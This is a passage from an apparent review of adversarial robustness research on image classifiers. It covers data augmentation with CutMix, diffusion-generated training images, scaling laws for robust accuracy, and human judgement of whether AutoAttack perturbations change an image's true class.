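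Wang and colleagues' results agree with what Rebuffi and colleagues had already found on a network of the same size. In the earlier work, adding CutMix to a million DDPM images left the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 at 60.73% and raised that of the larger WRN-70-16 only from 63.58% to 64.20%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that their findings contradict earlier research and that the benefit of augmentation may depend on the implementation.

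Under the ℓ2 limit, adding CutMix to DDPM images still improved robust accuracy over DDPM images alone, by 1.3 points on the smaller network and 2.1 on the larger. This fits the capacity explanation, since the ℓ2 attack is milder. Testing several augmentations on a large network with many generated images would give stronger evidence than tests on the WRN-28-10 can.

Other regularisers also become less useful as data grows. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) studied networks that are mathematically guaranteed to resist small perturbations. Adding 1, 5 or 10 million generated images almost closed the gap between training and test accuracy. As the gap shrank, removing regularisers such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, improved the results.

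### Data or prior knowledge?

Data augmentation makes new training images from existing ones without collecting more data. Mirroring a photograph of a dog, for example, teaches the network that a mirrored dog is still a dog, which the designer of the augmentation already knew. The thresholding layer of Schmidt and colleagues also replaced examples with knowledge about the images, but it built that knowledge into the network, whereas augmentation teaches it through examples. Augmentation should help less when the rule it teaches is wrong, and CutMix did gain little on SVHN, where the share of the area each image occupies is a poor guide to the label.

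Augmentation works partly by adding knowledge about images and partly by making single images harder to memorise. Even random labels can reduce robust overfitting, although they contain no information about images.

The generators DDPM and EDM learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so their images, unlike newly collected photographs, can't add new observations. They can add the generator's way of filling in between photographs, which depends on its design and training. The generated images make the existing information easier for adversarial training to use.

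The theorem's lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, including one that first augments its images or trains a generator on them, so neither step could get around the limit in the Gaussian problem. On CIFAR-10 these steps brought large gains, so the robust accuracies of 2020 were well below what 50,000 photographs allow. Adding photographs also helped, but the training procedure was a limit at that time too.

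Synthetic images may not convey everything useful that a generator has learned. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets compared with using synthetic images alone.

### How far can scaling go?

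Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the number of images, their quality and the size of the network act together. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss with a formula of this kind:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B_q}{D^{\beta}} + E_q$$

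*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, and the second shrinks as *D* grows. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. The subscript *q* marks the two quantities that depend on image quality, measured by FID. Poor images raise *E*, so no number of them can fully replace good ones.

The best use of more computation also depends on image quality. In one fit, a hundredfold increase in computation with good images (FID 1.76) calls for a network about 13 times as large and about 7 times as many images. With the worst images (FID 35.5), it calls for a network about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images.

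By this measure, Wang and colleagues' record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. A larger run, with a WRN-94-16 and 500 million training samples, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, a record at the time. Another network reached 71.7% after training only on generated images. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for testing robustness, still calls Wang and colleagues' 70.69% state of the art, although the 2024 results had already passed it.

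The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes training with TRADES, weight averaging and ten-step attacks throughout. A better method could reach the same accuracy with far less computation.

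Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. AutoAttack defeated the 73.71% network on 2,629 test images, and Bartoldson and colleagues showed the attacked versions to three members of their own team. Assuming these three would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. They did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the perturbations had confused people as well as the network.

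Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because too few of the four viewers had recognised the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, which suggests that the attack had changed what the picture showed. More training images cannot teach a network to give the original label to a horse that now looks like something else. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but three viewers from one team are a small sample, and the line between valid and invalid images depends on their judgement.
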